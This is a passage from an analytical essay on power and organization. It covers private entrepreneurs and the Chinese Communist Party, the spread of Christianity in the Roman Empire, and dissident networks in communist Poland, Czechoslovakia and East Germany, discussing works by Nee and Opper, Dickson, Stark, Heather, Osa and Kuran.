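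In *Capitalism from Below* (2012), the sociologist Victor Nee and the economist Sonja Opper examined how an economy of private firms grew out of this. They studied more than 700 manufacturing firms in the Yangzi delta, the region around Shanghai. They surveyed random samples of private companies in 2006 and 2009, ran another round in 2012, and held more than 130 long interviews with chief executives. They asked how owners had raised money, found suppliers and dealt with people who broke agreements.

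Nee and Opper argue that owners built for themselves what the state denied them. State banks preferred state firms, so founders relied on savings and on loans from relatives and friends. State firms also dominated the established supply chains, so private manufacturers set up their own networks and formed local clusters that specialized in a product. Because courts were unreliable, manufacturers depended on reputation. A supplier who cheated one customer in a small industrial town could expect the others to hear about it. Success attracted imitators, and private firms took market share from state firms long before the law fully recognized them. Nee and Opper write that the political elite "neither envisioned nor anticipated" this growth.

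This is close to a pure case of interstitial emergence, and it happened under a party that held all four sources of power. But the surveys are limited evidence for it, because they covered only firms that had survived, in one of the richest parts of China, and many owners were describing events of ten or twenty years earlier. The argument also understates what officials contributed. In Wenzhou, a coastal city that became famous for private business, local officials protected entrepreneurs when the national mood turned against them. Officials could expect promotion for economic growth, and some had money or relatives in the firms. The party had not intended to create a capitalist class, but some of its members knew they were allowing one to form.

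### How the party absorbed entrepreneurs

At least one entrepreneur used his firm to support political opposition. Wan Runnan, the head of the Stone computer company, backed the student protesters in Beijing in 1989. After the massacre of 4 June, he fled abroad and helped found a democratic movement in exile, while Stone continued to operate without him. That August, the Communist Party banned recruiting private business owners as members.

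Within a generation, the Chinese Communist Party reversed its policy of excluding entrepreneurs. On 1 July 2001, General Secretary Jiang Zemin proposed admitting them, and the party changed its rules the following year. Many were already members by then. The political scientist Bruce Dickson surveyed business owners and local officials in the late 1990s and again in 2005, and reported the results in *Red Capitalists in China* (2003) and *Wealth into Power* (2008). Most of the party members among the owners he surveyed had joined before they went into business. They were officials or managers who had used their connections to start a firm or take over a privatized one. Dickson found that owners with party ties tended to run larger firms and showed little interest in challenging the system that had made them rich.

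Surveys can't easily separate the effect of membership from the traits of the people who join, and few people in China will tell an interviewer that they would like to replace the government. Still, Dickson's results are consistent with the fact that Chinese business owners formed no independent political organization of any importance in the decades after 1989.

The party also placed organizations inside private firms. Its constitution requires a party cell wherever there are at least three full members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the cell's activities. According to party statistics, 73% of private firms had a party organization at the end of 2017. Neil Thomas, in *Party Committees in the Private Sector* (2020), used surveys by the official business federation that put the share at 48% in 2018, up from 27% in 2002. The surveys and the official count probably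 cover different sets of firms, so the upward trend is more reliable than either estimate of the share. China's first law devoted to the private economy, which took effect in May 2025, requires private businesses to uphold the party's leadership.

It is less clear what the cells do. Many seem to spend their time on study sessions, charity work and contacts with local government, and the secretary is often a manager or a relative of the owner. Such a cell may give the owner access to officials as much as it gives officials control over the owner. But it also gives the party an organization in the workplace, which its rivals lack. In Mann's terms, the owners and their employees remain organizationally outflanked, even where the cell only arranges volunteer work.

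### Why the outcomes differed

The Chinese government came to depend on private business far more than Frederick Barbarossa depended on Milan. Officials commonly credit the private sector with more than half of tax revenue and over 80% of urban jobs. Yet this dependence didn't enable China's entrepreneurs to demand charters, because the government needs the sector as a whole but can do without almost any particular firm, and the firms have no way of acting together against it.

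The Lombard cities could turn to a pope when they fell out with an emperor. Owners of private firms in China had a weaker option, which was to move to a district with friendlier officials. Competition between districts helped private firms grow. But the competing officials all owed their careers to the same party, and none could have protected a firm that the central leadership had decided to break.

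The history of the Hanseatic League, an association of mainly north German trading towns, suggests that merchants' choice of rulers mattered within Europe too. The League defeated Denmark, and the Treaty of Stralsund in 1370 gave it four Danish fortresses for fifteen years and two-thirds of their revenues. It did much worse against rulers who had consolidated their territory and found other merchants to work with. Ivan III of Moscow closed its trading post in Novgorod in 1494, and Elizabeth I, who had English merchants eager to replace the Germans, shut its London base in 1598.

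A bargain lasted when courts and arms backed it. After 1183, a Milanese merchant could take a claim against a neighbour to judges the city had chosen, and the city could close its gates to an army. Chinese law now protects private property, but the party supervises the judges who apply it. Owners have no armed force of their own, and it's hard to imagine the party allowing them one.

Credit worked differently in the two cases. European kings borrowed from merchants, who would not lend again to a king who robbed them. This did not always restrain kings, and Edward III of England stopped paying his Florentine bankers in the 1340s. Over time, though, lenders seem to have grown more confident. Mann cites figures showing that European interest rates had reached 8–10%, the typical Chinese level, by the fourteenth century and fell to 3–4% by the mid-eighteenth. He takes this fall as a sign that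 property had become more secure.

In China, the state is the main lender and decides who else may lend. Sun Dawu, who ran a large farming business in Hebei, borrowed from local villagers when banks would not lend to him, and in 2003 a court convicted him of illegally taking deposits. Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, arranged far more lending, about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, though banks and other outside institutions supplied nearly all the money. In October 2020 Ma, who was already a member of the Communist Party, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they had stopped what would have been the world's largest share offering, and in 2023 he gave up control of the company.

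Medieval Lombardy and modern China differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that one missing condition would have changed the result. Absorption also changed the Chinese Communist Party, which had come to power promising to abolish private capital and by 2002 was recruiting capitalists.

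## How did Christianity spread through the Roman Empire, and did it undermine imperial rule?

Like the Chinese Communist Party, Roman emperors eventually took in a group they had once shut out, but in Rome the emperors first tried to destroy that group, the Christians. Christianity began in the 30s AD as a small movement among Jews in Palestine. Emperors persecuted it across the Empire from 250, Constantine adopted it in 312, and by the end of the century it was the official religion.

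### The Christian ecumene

Mann's *Ideology transcendent* (2013), a chapter first published in his 1986 volume, contrasts two kinds of ideological power in the later Empire. An "immanent" ideology strengthens a group that already rules. Roman senators and town councillors from Spain to Syria had much the same education and style of life, so they recognized one another as belonging together. Christianity was a "transcendent" ideology, which Mann calls the "Christian ecumene", from a Greek word for the inhabited world. He argues that it combined extensive with intensive power and spread through all the major classes, mostly by diffusion. He admits that it only partly overcame class divisions.

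The culture of the Roman elite had little to offer people below it. A former slave who traded cloth at Corinth might be prosperous and well travelled, but he could not sit on the town council and had probably never studied Homer. Mann thinks the Empire's success had produced many people like this, and that they lacked community more than food. A Christian congregation gave them a community, along with a promise of eternal life. *Christian Number and Its Implications* (Hopkins, 1998) estimates that about half of those who reached 15 were dead by 50, which must have made that promise more attractive.

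Missionaries such as Paul travelled between trading towns by ship and Roman road, and wrote in Greek, which townspeople across the eastern provinces could understand. Kulikowski (2017) argues in *Christianity* that the religion could develop as it did only because the Empire had already opened such a large area to communication.

Few Christians could read what the missionaries wrote. Hopkins estimates that in the century after Jesus's death, the number of literate Christian men grew from a few dozen to perhaps two hundred. But one of them could read aloud to a roomful of people. Mann borrows the idea of a "two-step flow" from mass media research, which found that many people pick up ideas from a few acquaintances who follow the news closely.

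There is little sign that slaves were especially eager to convert to Christianity, though older accounts often described it as a religion of slaves and the poor. Converts included craftsmen, freedmen with money, some educated people and, by the late second century, a few town councillors. A master might share a ritual meal with his slave, but this did not free the slave.

### How the congregations held together

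For most of the first two centuries, Christians met in private houses. Hopkins suggests that around AD 100 there were about a hundred communities, each with perhaps twenty men, twenty women and thirty children. In such a small group, people notice who stays away and who takes help without giving any. But so few people could rarely support a full-time priest, and scattered groups were hard to keep to the same beliefs. Augustine, the North African bishop, later listed 88 heresies, and another bishop counted more than 150.

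Letters helped connect Christian communities. Hopkins calculates that if fifty communities had each sent only two letters a year between AD 50 and 150, they would have produced 10,000 letters, of which barely fifty survive. Christians also had to decide which visitors to trust, much as merchants did. An early church manual, the *Didache*, warned against travelling teachers who stayed more than three days without working, or who asked for money.

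By the third century, a single bishop usually led the Christians of each city. He supervised the clergy and the common fund, and could exclude members who broke the rules. A poor widow who was excluded lost her support as well as her friends. Excluding people was also risky for an illegal group. Augustine recorded that the Manichees, another banned religious group, hesitated to discipline offenders in Rome in case someone with a grudge reported the group. Hopkins suspects that early Christians had the same worry.

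Bishops met and wrote to one another, but none could command the rest. As late as 300, the church had "no central authority structure at all", according to the historian Peter Heather, quoted in *Christendom*, Bradatan's review of Heather's book of the same name.

### Why persecution failed

In about 112 Pliny, the governor of a province in northern Asia Minor, asked the emperor Trajan what to do about Christians. He had already executed some who refused to give up their faith and tortured two slave women to find out what happened at Christian meetings. He learned of nothing worse than prayers and simple meals. Trajan told him not to search for Christians and to ignore anonymous accusations. Pliny was to release anyone who worshipped the Roman gods and to punish those who refused.

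So the government knew about the network, regarded membership as a capital crime, and decided not to look for members. Hopkins thinks historians should ask why the Romans persecuted Christians "so little and so late". He suggests that there were too few Christians to seem important, and that Trajan's rule on accusations protected them. Mobs and individual governors killed Christians, but not often enough to threaten the religion.

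This changed under Decius, who became emperor in 249 and ordered the inhabitants of the Empire to sacrifice to the gods. Officials issued certificates to those who did. Many Christians gave in, including the bishop of Smyrna, and others bribed officials for certificates. The bishop of Rome, Fabian, died in January 250, and the Christians there managed without a successor for more than a year. Yet in 251 the next bishop, Cornelius, reported that his church was supporting 46 priests, over a hundred lesser clergy and employees, and 1,500 widows and other poor people.

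Decius died in battle that year. Valerian attacked the clergy and church property from 257 until the Persians captured him in 260, after which Christians had about forty years of peace. Diocletian and his co-emperors began the last and most severe persecution in 303. They had churches demolished and scriptures burned, although Constantine's father, who ruled Gaul and Britain, did little beyond pulling down buildings. Galerius had been one of the persecution's strongest supporters, but in 311, a year before Constantine's conversion, he called it off as he was dying and asked the Christians to pray for him.

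None of these campaigns lasted long enough to eliminate Christianity, whereas the rulers of seventeenth-century Japan persecuted Christians for generations and nearly succeeded. Roman emperors also depended on local officials, some of whom had little enthusiasm for persecution. Christians who had sacrificed could usually return to the church after penance, so a congregation might recover many of its lost members. Under the growth-and-exposure model given earlier, a network that grew as slowly as the church would have had almost no chance if each discovery had been fatal.

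Hopkins goes further and says that, in terms of numbers, "persecution was good for Christianity", because the church added the most members in the third century. But he infers this timing from a curve that assumes a constant percentage growth rate, which always puts the largest increases at the end. The evidence supports the weaker claim that persecution didn't stop the church from growing.

### Stark's growth estimate

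The curve comes from the sociologist Rodney Stark's *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, earlier authorities had assumed that Christianity needed mass conversions to spread so far. Stark showed that steady growth would have been enough. He started with 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and had their number increase by 40% every ten years, so that the number in year t is

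N = 1,000 × 1.4^((t − 40)/10)

Growth of 40 percent per decade would multiply the number of Christians by about 6,300 over the 26 decades from AD 40 to 300. Starting from 1,000 Christians, that gives 6.3 million in 300.

| Year | Christians | Share of 60 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 2% |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% |
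| 350 | 33.9 million | 56% |

Christianity could have grown by 40% a decade without a miracle. The Ehrman Blog's *The Rate of Christian Growth* points out that every ten Christians would have needed to bring in only four more people over ten years, and that the Mormon Church has grown at a similar rate. Hopkins converts the figure to about 3.4% a year and suggests that births could have supplied about one percentage point and conversions the rest. The Mormon comparison makes the rate believable, but Mormons had printing presses and railways, and we can't infer from their growth how fast Christians converted Romans.

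Almost everything in the calculation is an assumption. The 1,000 Christians in AD 40 are a guess. The population of 60 million and the estimate that about a tenth of the Empire was Christian by 300 are conventional figures. Stark's growth rate is roughly what it takes to get from 1,000 to that tenth, so the 6.3 million is not an independent finding. The result is also very sensitive to the rate. At 30% a decade there would have been about 900,000 Christians in 300, and at 50% about 38 million. Growth could not have continued at 40% for long, because Christians would have outnumbered the Empire's whole population by 370.

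Hopkins accepts all this and uses the curve anyway. He compares it to goalposts, arbitrarily placed but useful for measuring a game. He notes that real growth may have been faster or slower at first, or may have fluctuated. Adolf von Harnack, whose survey of the early sources historians still use, guessed that Christians rose from 7% of the population to 10% between 250 and 312. On Stark's curve they were only 2% in 250. If Harnack was right, growth had slowed a good deal before Constantine.

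Stark's estimates had one outside check, a count by the historian Roger Bagnall of people with recognizably Christian names in Egyptian papyri. According to Peter Turchin's blog, Stark learned of the study several years after making his estimates and thought its curve matched his own well. But this evidence covers only one province, and names are an imperfect guide to belief. A convert could keep the name of a pagan god, and a child with a Christian name might grow up to care little about the church.

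The total of 6 million Christians for the year 300 also looks high given Hopkins's estimate that about 15% of the Empire's population, or 9 million people, lived in towns. If Christians still lived mostly in towns, as many historians believe, they would have made up up to two-thirds of all townspeople. Either Christianity had already spread widely in the countryside, as it seems to have done in parts of Egypt and Asia Minor, or there were fewer Christians than the curve implies.

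Even a perfect census might not have settled the matter, because it is unclear whom to count. Ancient writers may have counted as Christians people who came to a few meetings, or who prayed to Christ and went on sacrificing to other gods. The historian Eric Rebillard argues that every estimate, Stark's included, assumes the outcome it is meant to explain. According to Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The triumph of Christianity redescribed* (2026), he examines inscriptions from Phrygia, in inland Asia Minor, and finds that it's often impossible to tell which religion a gravestone represents. Harnack had thought that almost half of Asia Minor was Christian by the early fourth century.

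### Heather's case for imperial patronage

In *Christendom* (2022), Heather denies that Christianity was on course to dominate the Empire before Constantine. According to Public Discourse, he argues that small elite networks, often based on marriage or personal and political connections, mattered more than bishops' preaching.

Heather thinks the late Roman state was too "rickety" to force an ideology on its subjects but could tempt them to adopt one. As the New York Review of Books describes his argument, a landowner who wanted a post or a favourable decision had to please somebody, who in turn had to please somebody closer to the emperor. Once emperors made clear they would not listen to pagans or heretics, the news travelled quickly down this chain of favours. Under Theodosius I (reigned 379–395), the state began to reserve public office for Christians who accepted the official creed. Heather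 thinks the Christianization of the Roman world began in earnest only then.

Events in North Africa give him some support. The Vandals, who conquered it in the fifth century, were Christians but rejected the creed that Theodosius had enforced. They used the same mixture of rewards and pressure to win over the local clergy. A document from Laon Cathedral indicates that by 484 a fifth of the bishops who had held to that creed had joined the Vandal church. Pressure could evidently break up parts of a well-organized church when those applying it offered another church to join.

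Brown (1993), in *Aspects of the Christianisation of the Roman World*, also doubts that imperial laws simply crushed the old religions. He describes an upper class that generally disliked religious violence and was reluctant to sort people into exclusive camps. Long after Constantine's conversion, many people still believed in many gods. At Bath, a man named Anianus asked the goddess Sulis Minerva to find whoever had stolen his six silver coins, "whether a gentile or a Christian". Brown thinks most people in Europe and the Middle East did not see the world in Christian terms even after Christianity had officially won. If he is right, the Christian majority that Stark's curve gives for 350 must have included many people who were only slightly Christian.

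Heather's critics object that he makes ordinary believers too passive. The New York Review of Books cites Patrick as a counterexample. He was a Briton whom Irish raiders enslaved when he was a teenager. He escaped, returned to Ireland as a preacher in the fifth century, and founded a church beyond the Empire's frontier. No emperor backed him, and he believed the Holy Spirit had sent him. Public Discourse criticizes Heather's book for starting in the fourth century and omitting the first three.

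That omission limits what his argument can explain. Patronage may explain how Christians became a majority, but Constantine could only patronize a church that already existed. By 312 it had bishops in hundreds of towns, and it had survived Diocletian's persecution with no sympathetic emperor in most of the Empire. Kreider's *Worship and Evangelism in Pre-Christendom* (1994) notes that writers of the second and third centuries already remarked on its growth. Mann's theory fits this earlier period well. But nobody knows whether the church would have kept growing without the emperors' support, and Stark's figures can't settle the question because they assume the same growth rate continued after 312.

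### What the emperors gained and lost

Constantine gave the church money and buildings, and exempted its clergy from expensive local duties. In 325 he summoned bishops to the Council of Nicaea and declared its rulings binding on all Christians. His successors exiled bishops who disagreed with them. By absorbing the church, the emperors changed the Empire's religion but left its army, its tax system and most of its landowners in place.

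Kulikowski identifies two consequences that nobody foresaw. By trying to enforce orthodoxy, emperors strengthened the church's regional groupings and lines of communication, which could then survive without the emperors. Emperors also intervened constantly in church affairs but could not settle what Christians should believe, so people looked to other authorities for guidance. Constantine used force against the Donatists in North Africa but gave up in 321, and they were still there a century later. In 390, after Theodosius's soldiers massacred civilians at Thessalonica, Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, wrote that he could not celebrate communion in the emperor's presence until he repented. Theodosius did public penance, though later writers invented the detail that Ambrose barred him at the church door.

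But an emperor who did penance still commanded the army, and Ambrose wasn't trying to replace him. Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian, thought Christianity had helped to weaken the Empire, partly by drawing men and money into the church. The church certainly took both, but the eastern half of the Empire was at least as Christian as the western half and outlasted it by almost a thousand years, so Christianity alone cannot explain why the West fell. The cost of defence, which Mann and Jones emphasize, is a better explanation, along with the loss of the provinces that had paid for it.

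When imperial government broke down in Gaul, bishops were often the most important officials left in the cities. Sidonius Apollinaris, a landowner and the son-in-law of an emperor, became bishop of Clermont in about 470 and helped organize its defence against the Visigoths. The church had given men of his class an alternative to imperial office. It later provided some of the trust between strangers that Mann thinks medieval trade required.

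Heather presents this later church as less independent than Mann does. He argues that kings and local rulers controlled religion for most of the early Middle Ages, and that a powerful papacy developed only in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The two views are partly compatible, because Mann's argument depends more on shared ritual than on orders from Rome. But if each king controlled his own bishops, the church would have been less able to restrain him.

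### Confucianism, Islam and Hindu caste

Rome was unusual in adopting a religion that it had tried to destroy. In *A comparative excursus into the world religions*, Mann (1986) thinks that ideological power on the scale of early Christianity has been rare, appearing only between about 600 BC and AD 700. He counts four world religions or philosophies that rose to power in that period, but he derives no law from them because each is unique in some respects. He calls them "tracklayers" because they seem to have redirected the history of whole civilizations that had until then developed along similar lines.

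Confucianism mostly reinforced existing power. Confucius, a teacher, died in 479 BC without finding a ruler who would put his ideas into practice. More than three centuries later, the Han emperors made texts associated with him the basis of official education. These texts taught respect for parents, elders and superiors, and gave officials across China a shared culture. In Mann's terms, this shared culture was closer to the immanent morale of the Roman ruling class than to the Christian ecumene.

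Islam began beyond the effective control of two empires, the Byzantine and the Persian. Unlike the early Christians, Muhammad's followers at Medina had their own government and army, so they did not need an emperor to convert to gain political power. Within about thirty years of Muhammad's move to Medina in 622, Muslim armies had destroyed the Persian Empire and taken Syria and Egypt from the Byzantines. The new rulers, the caliphs, governed in the name of Islam, but they had no more success than Roman emperors in settling doctrine. In 833 the caliph al-Ma'mun began forcing judges and scholars to accept his view that God had created the Quran. His successors abandoned the policy within twenty years.

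In India, Hindu caste needed much less help from a central state. It ranked people by birth, with the Brahmans, a hereditary priesthood, at the top, and governed whom they could marry, whom they could eat with and often what work they did. These rules controlled more of daily life than any Roman official could, and they held across warring kingdoms. A king might lose his throne without much changing in the villages he had ruled. Caste was transcendent in that it crossed political boundaries, but it strengthened inequality within them. It also kept people with similar grievances apart, one of the obstacles to resistance that Clegg describes.

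## How did dissidents organize inside communist party-states?

In communist Poland, too, workers, Catholics and students had similar grievances, but for a long time after 1945 they usually clashed with the government at different times and with little help from one another. By 1981 many of them belonged to Solidarity, an independent trade union with about three times as many members as the ruling Communist Party.

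### How Polish protesters came together

Communist Poland was a fused power regime, but less completely so than the Soviet Union. After unrest in 1956, the party stopped forcing peasants into collective farms, and most farmland stayed in private hands. The party also released Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, the head of the Polish Catholic Church, whom it had detained for three years. The Church had its own hierarchy and a university at Lublin, and its highest authority, the pope, lived in Rome. It was also one of the few organizations that could gather large numbers of people without the party's permission. But the bishops had a lot to lose, so they were usually cautious.

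Poland's communist party also set social groups against one another. When students protested against the banning of a classic play in March 1968, it organized rallies where workers denounced them. *Ruling by Other Means* (Ekiert, Perry and Yan, 2020) calls such campaigns "state-mobilized movements" and criticizes research on protest for usually treating the state only as a target. Most students stayed away in December 1970, when shipyard workers on the Baltic coast went on strike over food prices and soldiers shot dozens of them.

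In June 1976 the government raised prices again, then backed down within a day when strikes broke out. Police beat strikers in the city of Radom and at the Ursus tractor factory near Warsaw, and many lost their jobs. That September, fourteen people announced a Workers' Defence Committee, known by its Polish initials as KOR. They included a priest, elderly socialists and younger activists with experience of 1968. KOR raised money for the workers' families, found them lawyers and sent observers to their trials.

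KOR's members published their names, addresses and telephone numbers so that a sacked worker in Radom would know whom to call. This openness also meant that an informer could tell the police little that they couldn't read in KOR's own bulletins. Under the growth-and-exposure model given earlier, such exposure should have led to the group's destruction. The police did beat and repeatedly arrest its members, but they did not destroy the committee, probably in part because the government owed large sums to Western banks and wanted to avoid a scandal abroad.

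Uncensored publishing needed more secrecy, because the state controlled printing machines and paper. Printers bought paper in small quantities, smuggled in duplicators and moved the machines from flat to flat. Authors often signed their work, while the people who printed it stayed hidden. One of these publications was *Robotnik* ("The Worker"), a newspaper that KOR's supporters distributed in factories from 1977. It reported on conditions in other workplaces, so readers could learn that other workers shared their problems.

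One of its editors, Bogdan Borusewicz, had studied at the Catholic university in Lublin and worked with KOR. In 1978 he helped a small group in Gdańsk set up an unofficial trade union. It attracted Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator, and Lech Wałęsa, an electrician who had taken part in the strike of 1970. In June 1979, John Paul II, the first Polish pope, spent nine days in Poland. Millions came to see him, and Church volunteers kept much of the crowd in order. Many people later remembered the visit as the moment they saw how many others felt as they did, though later events may have shaped those memories.

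In *Solidarity and Contention* (2003), the sociologist Maryjane Osa used documents to reconstruct the opposition groups active in successive waves of protest from the 1950s onwards, and mapped the ties created by activists who belonged to more than one group. Earlier waves had failed to unite the different kinds of protester, but Osa finds that they left an "organizational residue" of contacts and experience that Solidarity could build on. By the late 1970s the groups were better connected and shared a political language that made coalitions easier. Shared membership is only indirect evidence of cooperation, since someone can belong to two groups without bringing them together, and groups that kept no records are hard to include. Still, her findings make it difficult to see the strikes of 1980 as a sudden outburst by people with no history of organizing.

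### Solidarity from 1980 to 1989

On 14 August 1980, workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk went on strike after management sacked Walentynowicz. Two days later they won a pay rise, and many were ready to go home. Walentynowicz and others persuaded some of them to stay on behalf of smaller workplaces that had struck in sympathy. Delegates from these workplaces formed a joint committee, whose first demand was trade unions independent of the party. The strikers stayed inside the yard instead of marching into the streets, where soldiers had shot at workers in 1970. When the government cut Gdańsk's telephone lines, couriers took the news to KOR's contacts in Warsaw, and Western radio stations broadcast it back to Poland.

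The government gave in on 31 August. By the following year Solidarity had nearly 10 million members in a country of about 36 million, and around a million of them also belonged to the Communist Party. KOR had never had more than a few dozen members and perhaps a few thousand helpers, so most of Solidarity's members can't have come from the earlier networks. They came from workplaces the state had built. The party had put thousands of workers with the same employer and the same complaints into a single shipyard, a modern example of Mann's point that rulers create the means for others to organize.

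In the Gdańsk agreement, Solidarity's leaders accepted the party's leading role in the state, partly because they feared a Soviet invasion. But the party could hardly keep its monopoly of power while sharing control of the economy with an independent union. On the night of 12–13 December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led both the party and the government, imposed martial law. Police and soldiers detained thousands of activists and cut the telephones. Three days later, police shot nine miners dead at the Wujek colliery. Solidarity could stop production but had no weapons, and the authorities broke the strikes within about two weeks.

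Some of the union survived underground. Ten days before martial law, its officials in Wrocław had withdrawn 80 million zlotys from its bank account and taken the money to the local archbishop for safekeeping. Zbigniew Bujak, Solidarity's leader in the Warsaw region, avoided arrest until 1986. Activists printed an underground weekly, *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, throughout the period. Western trade unions and the CIA sent money and equipment, which the Polish police could intercept but not stop at the source. Even so, the organization shrank. A national strike it called for November 1982 failed, and the government created new official unions, which several million people joined.

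By the late 1980s the Polish government needed price rises and other unpopular reforms, and in 1987 it lost a referendum on them. Strikes broke out in the spring and summer of 1988. They were smaller than those of 1980, and many of the strikers had been children then. The government asked Wałęsa to help end the strikes and agreed to talks with Solidarity in return. The underground had preserved Solidarity as an organization the government could bargain with, though Solidarity could no longer shut down the country.

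The round-table talks ended in April 1989 with a compromise. Solidarity became legal again and could compete for 35% of the seats in the lower house of parliament and for every seat in a new upper house. The communists expected to keep control. But on 4 June voters gave Solidarity nearly all the seats it could win, and a second round completed its victory. Two small parties that had obeyed the communists for decades then changed sides. Within three months of the election, their votes made Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic journalist and adviser to Solidarity, the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc.

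### Benda's parallel polis and Havel's greengrocer

Dissidents in neighbouring Czechoslovakia had fewer gaps to work in. The Church was weaker there, and the government had dismissed hundreds of thousands of people from the party or their jobs after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968. In January 1977 about 240 people signed Charter 77, which asked the government to respect the human rights it had promised to uphold. Officials sacked, interrogated and sometimes imprisoned the signatories.

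Václav Benda, a Catholic mathematician who had signed Charter 77, thought moral protest alone would wear out its signatories. In his 1978 essay *The Parallel "Polis"* (*polis* is Greek for city-state), he proposed that they create their own institutions. People could teach one another in private flats, copy banned books, perform music, circulate news and support those who had lost their jobs. Benda also wanted to use official institutions where people could still improve them. He was least confident about a parallel economy, since the state was almost the only employer. His proposal closely resembled what Mann later called interstitial emergence, except that Benda was advising people to do it deliberately.

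The playwright Václav Havel made a related argument that year in *The Power of the Powerless*. He imagined a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan, but he knows that leaving it out could cause him trouble. Displaying it shows his superiors that he obeys them and helps make obedience look normal to passersby. Havel thought such gestures made each person both a victim of the system and a small part of it.

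If the greengrocer takes the sign down, he may lose his position and his children may lose their chance of higher education. Havel says the authorities have to punish him because he has shown others that they can refuse. Havel called refusal "living within the truth" and thought it could affect politics in ways nobody could foresee. He welcomed Benda's parallel institutions but warned against turning them into a refuge for a few people who no longer cared about everyone else.

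Havel wrote the essay for a planned book by Czechoslovak and Polish dissidents. Bujak, who worked at Ursus in Poland, recalled that it arrived there in 1979, when he and his friends had begun to doubt whether their efforts were worthwhile. He said it encouraged them to continue. In Czechoslovakia, though, fewer than 2,000 people had signed Charter 77 by 1989. Benda and Havel described how a network could keep going under a hostile state, but they had no plan for reaching the millions who conformed.

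### Mass protest without much organization in East Germany

East Germans had even less independent organization. Small groups concerned with peace, human rights and the environment met mainly in Protestant churches, and the secret police had informers in many of the groups. The opposition also kept losing experienced people to West Germany, which gave them citizenship as soon as they arrived. The East German government expelled some critics and released others from prison in exchange for payment.

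Yet the protests of autumn 1989 grew extremely fast. They began in Leipzig rather than East Berlin, which Partisan Review (1995) points out had better supplies of food and services than the rest of the country. People in Leipzig had been attending Monday prayers for peace at the church of St Nicholas since the early 1980s, and some began to demonstrate afterwards. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) stresses that no group organized this gathering. But because of the prayers, a person who wanted to protest could go to the city centre on a Monday evening and expect to find others.

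The marchers could not have known that nobody would attack them. The government had assembled 8,000 police, soldiers and secret policemen and told hospitals to prepare beds, according to a book by the historian Mary Elise Sarotte that Timothy Garton Ash discussed in the New York Review of Books in 2009. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Earlier resistance also mattered, even where it had produced no organization. Kopstein argues in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* that "otherwise powerless workers" wore down the state over four decades by working slowly and resisting attempts to raise their output, which made the economy harder to reform. Like the barbarians who drained the Roman treasury, they could weaken a regime without outflanking it.

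Weak organization did hurt East Germany's dissidents once the regime collapsed. In the free election of March 1990, the alliance that included New Forum, the best-known dissident group, won 2.9% of the vote. Parties with West German partners and money did far better. In Poland, Solidarity had leaders whom voters knew, and it formed the next government.

### Kuran's account of hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran argues that huge protests can follow years of apparent calm because people who dislike a government hide their opinions while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) developed the idea before the East European revolutions, using the French, Russian and Iranian ones. In his view, preference falsification makes it natural that people fail to foresee revolutions. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland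 that older people like him would not live to see Russia's revolution. Sixty years later, a CIA study called Iran stable 16 months before the Shah fled.

In his model, a person chooses between publicly supporting the government and publicly supporting the opposition. Let S be the opposition's share of public support and x the strength of the person's private preference for the opposition, from 0 to 1. The person joins the opposition when

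F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

A person gains f(S) socially from being a known opponent of the government and f(1 − S) from being a known supporter, where S is the opposition's share of the population. Each side can offer its supporters more as it grows. N is the satisfaction of behaving honestly, which is larger when public behaviour is closer to private belief. As S rises, the social gain from opposing the government increases and the gain from supporting it falls, so a person may switch sides without changing their beliefs. The level of S at which this happens is the person's threshold. Granovetter (1978) had used the same idea to explain why people join riots.

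Kuran applied the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), using an example of ten people. Each person has a threshold, which is the percentage of the group that must already be protesting before that person will join.

| Thresholds of the ten people (%) | Protest stops at |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |

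In the first row, one person protests whatever happens, but nobody will join at 10%. In the second row, the second person is slightly braver and joins, which brings protest to 20%. That is enough for the third person, and each newcomer then brings in another until only the last person holds out. Nine of the ten thresholds are the same in both rows, so even a very good opinion survey might miss the difference. The chain can also break easily. If the third person's threshold had been 30, protest in the second row would have stopped at 20%.

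Kuran's theory fits the speed of events in Leipzig, and it explains why almost everyone found the collapse unsurprising afterwards. Once people no longer had to hide their grievances, they could talk about them, and historians could build explanations from what they said. But the theory is hard to test, because researchers can't observe thresholds beforehand, and afterwards they can propose a set of thresholds to fit nearly any outcome. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) mentions a similar difficulty in checking such models against real data, because the models depend on private preferences and people's sense of identity.

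The model also assumes that people know how large the opposition is, which a censored press makes difficult. *The Power of Commitment in Cooperative Social Action* (Brichoux and Johnson 2002) simulated up to 1,000 people on a grid of 1,600 squares, each able to see only those nearby. Ordinary people joined when they thought their participation would make the most difference, while activists protested whatever happened. Under some settings protest spread without activists, and under others it failed even with them. Under settings between these, a small number of activists could turn a quiet society into one with large and lasting protests. The simulation left out imprisonment, which makes its activists more effective than real ones. The result still suggests that dissidents' importance depends on the situation, and that a group could have no effect for years and then become decisive.

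Another disagreement concerns what people learned in 1989. Brichoux and Johnson favour the view of the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argued that East Europeans already knew their governments were unpopular, but now came to believe that these governments would give in. A protester in Leipzig might have known since 1981 that most Poles disliked communism, but he could not see until 1989 that a communist government would hand over power to them.

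Rewards for taking part seem to have mattered less in Czechoslovakia than many economic theories imply. Saxonberg (1999), in *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, notes that demonstrations took place after working hours and that few people marched from their workplaces together, so organizers could not check who came and neighbours could not punish those who stayed at home. This is also a problem for Kuran's explanation if it assumes that people joined mainly to protect their reputations, though he allows that some protest because they are tired of lying.

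### How much did dissidents cause?

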